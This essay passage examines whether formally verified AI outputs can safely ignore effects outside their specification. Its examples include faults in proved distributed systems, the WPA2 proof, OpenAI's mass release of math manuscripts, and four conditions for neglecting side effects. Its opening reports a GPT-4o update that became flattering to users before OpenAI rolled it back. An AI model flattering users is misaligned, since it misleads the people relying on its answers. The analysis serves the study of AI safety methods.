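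The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behavioural problems block a launch even if users liked the new model. All of this comes from OpenAI's own account.

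### How long the harms went unmeasured

| System | In use by | First measurement of the kind described here | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-risk score | 2013 | 2019 | At least 6 years |
| Twitter's ranked feed | 2016 | 2023 | About 7 years |
| Scheduling software | About 2006 | 2018 | About 12 years |
| GPT-4o update | April 2025 | None published | OpenAI noticed the problem in 3 days |

The dates for the health score and the scheduling software are the earliest the studies mention, so the true delays may be longer. Surveys had already documented unstable hours, but the Gap experiment was the first randomized test of a broad attempt to make schedules steadier.

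One reason OpenAI noticed its problem quickly is that the people affected were its own users, whose feedback it was reading. The model's behaviour also changed within two days, so users could compare it with what they remembered. If the model had become more flattering gradually over a year, they might not have noticed.

The other harms were less visible to the people who could stop them. Patients had never heard of the score, so they had little reason to complain about it. Store managers understood the harm that bad schedules did, but headquarters rarely heard about it. Twitter's users could see that a tweet was angry, but not whether the ranking had put it in their feed. In these three cases, somebody had to collect data that the system did not need for its target before the harm could be recognized. An operator who verifies a plan and then monitors only the modelled variables could take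 just as long to discover harm elsewhere.

### What a proof would have changed

A proof that the health score predicted costs accurately would not have helped the patients the score passed over. Even strong evidence that a system met its target gives no information about variables outside that target, and the same is true of verified outputs. A general limit on side effects might not have helped either, because the unequal spending existed before the score did.

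The four cases are a poorer guide to what happens when the specification contains hard limits. A system that maximizes a score can accept more harm in exchange for more engagement or lower costs, whereas a verifier can reject every output that breaks a limit. For the health score, one such limit would be

|E[H | R, Black] − E[H | R, White]| ≤ 0.2 for every score R,

where H is the number of chronic illnesses and E is the average. The score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have failed, because the difference was 1.0 at the 97th percentile. The check would need health records as well as costs, and a limit based on past patients might not hold for new ones.

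Schedules are easier to check because the verifier can read them in full. It could, for example, reject any that gave somebody less than 11 hours between shifts. But a limit can also leave things out. Gap required stores to publish schedules two weeks ahead, and they did so nearly 90% of the time. Headquarters still kept changing promotions and deliveries afterwards, which the rule did not prevent because it covered only the publication date.

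Flattery and political hostility are harder to define. Milli and colleagues got similar results when GPT-4 rather than readers judged the tweets, so a company could require that such a model rate no more than a certain share of posts as hostile. The proof would cover only the model's ratings, which might stop matching real hostility once writers learned what the model missed.

In each of the four cases, somebody had described the problem or a likely cause of it beforehand, and a broader specification could have included at least part of it. That offers supporters of verification some encouragement, but it may be an effect of how the cases came to light. Researchers measure harms they already suspect, so a harm nobody imagined would probably be missing from any such collection. The four systems are also well known because they went wrong, so they show that outside effects can be large but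 not how often a system that meets its target causes them.

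## Whether the influence is negligible in narrow technical fields

The last disagreement about verified outputs is whether developers who keep to narrow technical fields can ignore the effects their safety models leave out. A theorem or a circuit design reaches far fewer people than the health-risk score or the social feeds, each of which affected millions.

### The claim and how much work it covers

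Ammann thinks verification suits well-understood, non-chaotic fields such as electrical grids and supply chains. She accepts that each application would be narrow, but expects the same workflow to produce many of them. Omohundro thinks a powerful AI could solve any problem people want solved while accepting only formal problem statements and returning only solutions with proofs. It would need no goals of its own and no freedom to act.

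Neither argument shows that the omitted effects are small. Ammann's is about which fields people can model, and Omohundro's is about what an AI needs to be able to do. Concluding that the effects are negligible also requires assuming that few people react to such outputs. The charging plan is a counterexample because it was a proved solution for an electrical grid, yet tens of thousands of car owners reacted to it.

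Critics also ask how much economically valuable work such fields cover. In the post, Ammann says only that there are more suitable fields than people might think. In ARIA's programme thesis, Ammann looks for applications that could each be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Sixty applications worth £500 million a year each would equal about 1% of Britain's annual output of roughly £3 trillion. That would be an excellent return on a research programme but a small part of what people want from AI.

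Her list of possible fields starts with cryptographic software and computer chips. It also includes vaccine supply chains, airspace management and deciding which patients to treat first, where many more people would react to the outputs. Including these fields makes the claim broader, but it also makes it less plausible that the omitted effects are negligible.

### Faults at the edges of proved software

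Software should be one of the easiest cases, because the verifier can read all the code. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested this in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, using three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that must keep their data consistent even if one crashes. Together, the prototypes had about 108,000 lines of code, and each came with a computer-checked proof.

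The researchers read the code, disrupted the network and the files, and checked whether a fault in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 faults.

| Where the fault was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries, a tool could accept incorrect programs. |
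| Unverified code linking the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A Verdi server crashed if a client's request arrived in pieces. |
| The proved protocols | 0 | None |

The last row is a success for verification. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no faults in the protocols, although they looked specifically for them and such faults are common even in mature unverified systems. The 16 faults they did find were at the interface between the verified parts and everything else. This interface typically had only a few hundred lines of code, and a testing tool the researchers built for it detected 13 of the faults.

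Chapar's algorithm, for example, assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates using a method that can lose or duplicate messages. When an old update arrived twice, the receiving server applied it again and could overwrite a newer one. A user might then see the reply to a message but not the message itself.

Containment failed here because the real network duplicated messages, a possibility the model excluded. The network would have done this whatever software the servers ran, so the failure was an ordinary modelling error and not a returning effect. The study is good evidence that even experts make wrong assumptions about the surroundings of a narrow technical system, but not that the system changes those surroundings.

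IronFleet's specification left out a requirement that users would care about, which is a case of hidden harm. If the network duplicated a command to add one to a counter, the counter could go up by two and the proved statement would still be true.

### The proof for Wi-Fi security

Something similar happened to WPA2, then the usual security standard for Wi-Fi. When a device joins a WPA2 network, the two exchange four messages to agree on an encryption key. In 2005, Changhua He, John Mitchell and colleagues published a proof that this exchange keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm the other's identity. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within range could still read some of the traffic.

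The encryption is secure only if a certain counter never repeats a value under the same key. The model used in the 2005 proof covered who could learn the key, but not when a device installs it. When a device installed the same key a second time, it also reset the counter, repeating values and weakening the encryption. Nobody had learned the key, so the 2005 result was still true.

The omitted variable in this case was a counter inside the device. Restricting an AI to a technical field removes many people and markets from the list of omitted variables, but some technical variables may remain. These are usually easier to deal with once found. Manufacturers fixed this weakness with software updates, and a better model can include the counter. There is no comparable update for how car owners respond to an hour of low prices.

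### Verified components that held up

Other verified components have a strong record. CompCert is a compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, and it has a proof that the translation preserves the program's meaning. Studies that found hundreds of faults in ordinary compilers found none in the parts of CompCert that the proof covers. DARPA's testers also failed to break the components they attacked, including seL4, although seL4's proof did not cover timing.

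Unverified code written from a formal specification has a weaker record. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a formal specification, yet Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* describes faults in working versions of it. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in finding such faults. But it also expects programmers who started without a specification would make many orders of magnitude more mistakes.

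This record comes from a limited range of projects. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reports considerable disagreement about whether formal verification is practical beyond a few expensive, life-critical systems.

AI could make verified code much cheaper to produce, but AI-written verified code has not been in use long enough to have a comparable record. So far there is better evidence of AI's speed than of its reliability. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, AI agents reached the result in about 88 hours and needed another 17 to write and check it in Lean. Ammann mentions that the AI model Claude Opus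 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line program for biologists, which would take people an estimated 2 to 17 weeks, but she argues that the ability to verify software has not kept up with the ability to write it.

If proofs become easy to produce, programmers could also verify the linking code where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the faults, but somebody would still have to describe the network and the disk correctly. Antithesis makes the same point about ordinary code, which is only as reliable as the assumptions of the person or language model that wrote it.

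### What happened after OpenAI released 722 manuscripts

Publishing a theorem can affect parts of the world that the safety model leaves out. Mathematics still looks like the best case for ignoring such effects, because people's reactions to a theorem can't make it false.

OpenAI released a small set of results in August 2026. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company said its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs, and it took responsibility for their correctness. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used per result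 at the equivalent of about three hours on ChatGPT Pro.

Most of the manuscripts were not verified outputs in the sense used here. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that 300 of 719 manuscripts, about 42%, had Lean versions of their main results. OpenAI withdrew the other three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and it revised 14 more, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

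A Lean proof may not verify the paper that comes with it. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found that they did not correspond. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who checks the paper line by line might therefore be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

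The release also made work for other people. The physicist Peter Woit called it a "slopocalypse". *IA : les mathématiciens déjà débordés*, in L'Express, explains that he meant the term to apply even if every result is true, because many experts would still need months to check them. The advisory group OpenAI had consulted said that its involvement did not validate the results and that publication was only the first step towards understanding them.

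In November, DeMillo and Lipton called the release "industrial pollution" of mathematics (*The Industrialization of Noise*, 2026). They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and generalizing its proof, and that people have only so much attention for this. Both have long been sceptical of formal verification, and made a similar argument about computer programs in a famous 1979 paper, which Omohundro blames for setting computer science back by decades. But their point about attention would hold even if every manuscript had a correct Lean proof, since a computer can check a proof without anybody understanding it.

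Some of the effects were on careers. *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026) reports that Constantin Kogler, a young researcher in Princeton, had spent ten days with a colleague working to understand and rewrite a proof found by GPT-6 Astra. He then learned that OpenAI had published a proof of the same conjecture, and he posted his own paper four hours later. The article also reports a more serious claim by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, that the release had undermined young mathematicians' research programmes. Buckmaster is not a neutral witness, because he had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem and was in a dispute with OpenAI.

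Researchers may also become more secretive. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in September that even a rumour about someone's project could now set off a huge AI effort to finish it first (quoted in Willison, 2026). He worried that researchers would stop sharing promising ideas. Steven Sivek, another mathematician, told reporters that colleagues were already more reluctant to discuss unfinished work.

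Others welcomed the results. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer called OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems deeply creative and wrote that both used a trick he had used in his own research. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences that help people understand major AI results.

AI can also help with checking. Tim Gehrunger, a researcher at ETH Zurich, published the results of AI reviews that looked for counterexamples in mathematics papers. The reviews found a major error in about 6% of 656 papers from before August 2026, but in only 1.5% of 137 papers from August and September. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports these figures and adds that many mathematicians now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them. This may explain the improvement, though the lower rate represents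 only two papers.

At the end of October, mathematicians were still debating how authors should disclose their use of AI and who should do the work of checking. The evidence is mostly what people said within weeks of the release. It shows that publishing correct mathematics can have effects beyond the mathematics itself, but not how large they are. To measure the effect on careers, researchers would need to withhold some problems from an AI, in an experiment similar to the French employment one.

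### One manuscript and hundreds

The objections to the release are mostly about volume, and a simple queue shows why volume matters. In this invented example, the referees in one branch of mathematics can check 300 papers a year. If papers arrive at random and the referees deal with them one at a time, with checking times that vary at random, the average time until a paper has been checked is

1 / (300 − λ) years,

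where λ is the number of papers that arrive each year.

| Papers a year | Average time until checked |
|---|---|
| 240 | 6 days |
| 290 | 37 days |
| 299 | 1 year |
| 300 or more | Grows without limit |

How much one more paper adds to the average review time depends on how busy the referees are. At 240 papers a year, it adds about two and a half hours, which could reasonably be called negligible if that paper is judged by itself. When the referees are almost fully occupied, one more paper can add months.

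DeMillo and Lipton count 17 branches of mathematics in OpenAI's release, an average of about 42 manuscripts per branch. If the referees in a branch had time for 60 extra papers a year, they would need about eight months to review these. If a company released 42 manuscripts per branch every month, each branch's backlog would grow by 444 a year. Each manuscript could still be correct and almost harmless on its own.

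The manuscripts can affect even mathematicians who choose not to read them. Young researchers may not know whether an unchecked proof has already solved their problem, though AI reviewers may help the review system handle more papers. Tao compares learning that a solution exists to hearing a spoiler for a film.

As with the petrol stations' pricing software, a verifier that checks one output at a time cannot detect this kind of harm. A limit on volume has to apply to the developer or to the whole field.

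### Correct designs and what people do with them

The effects of a result also depend on what people do with it. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. Hindustan Times reports that the hypothesis matters in fields from computational biology to database management. If the disproof is correct, people in those fields have a reason to look for faster methods. The proof doesn't show which methods they will find or what they will use them for.

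Omohundro points out that semiconductor engineers follow design rules that give strong guarantees of how a chip will behave. A verifier can prove that a layout multiplies numbers correctly, but the proof is the same whether manufacturers put the chip in a hearing aid or a missile.

It is reasonable to hold the buyer responsible for the missile, and people treat buyers of steel and electricity the same way. But the buyer's responsibility does not make the chip's influence negligible. A developer who relies on this division of responsibility still needs laws, export controls or contracts to govern what buyers do.

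### When neglect is defensible

Four conditions make it safer to ignore omitted variables:

- **Closed interface.** The output can affect its surroundings only through channels in the model.
- **Few readers.** Few people see the output and can change their behaviour because of it.
- **Low volume.** The effects of separate outputs do not add up faster than people can deal with them.
- **Reversible use.** Somebody can withdraw the output and undo most of its effects in time.

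A closed interface helps with containment. The other conditions limit the harm an overlooked effect can do, but they don't show that there is none.

| Output | Closed interface | Few readers | Low volume | Reversible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | No, if published | Usually | Yes for one, no for hundreds | Partly |
| Chip layout | Mostly | Yes | One design, perhaps millions of copies | Only before manufacture |
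| Grid schedule | Only if software controls the chargers | No, if it includes a published price | One a night | Mostly |
| Written recommendation | No | Sometimes | Rarely, because text is cheap | Often not |

For a single theorem in pure mathematics, ignoring the influence is usually defensible. The proof can still affect people outside the safety model, but few will read it and fewer will act on it. An author can withdraw a proof that turns out to be false, but mathematicians who have read a correct proof will still know the result. Ignoring the influence is much harder to defend when a result has immediate practical uses, such as a fast method for factoring large numbers, or when hundreds of theorems are released together.

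A chip layout comes close to a closed interface if the model includes timing, heat and power as well as logic. Engineers can then leave most of the outside world out of a proof that the circuit works. They should test the proof's assumptions more strictly than a mathematician would, because a chip is hard to change after a factory has made a million copies. The proof doesn't justify ignoring how people will use the chip.

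Neglecting the owners' habits in a grid schedule is defensible if software and a lock control the chargers, but not if the schedule includes a published cheap hour. The operator can change the schedule the next night, but that does not repair damage from an overload. In both cases, somebody has to check other households' bills.

An AI's influence is hardest to dismiss as negligible when its output is a written recommendation. Suppose an AI advises an engineer to postpone replacing a transformer, with a proof that the forecast load stays within the transformer's rating. Only the engineer reads the advice at first, but they may use it to justify a budget cut, and a manager may apply it to 50 other transformers. The operator could come closer to meeting the four conditions by limiting the AI to two answers, "replace" and "inspect again in six months", for one named transformer, and by having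 staff record what they do with each answer.
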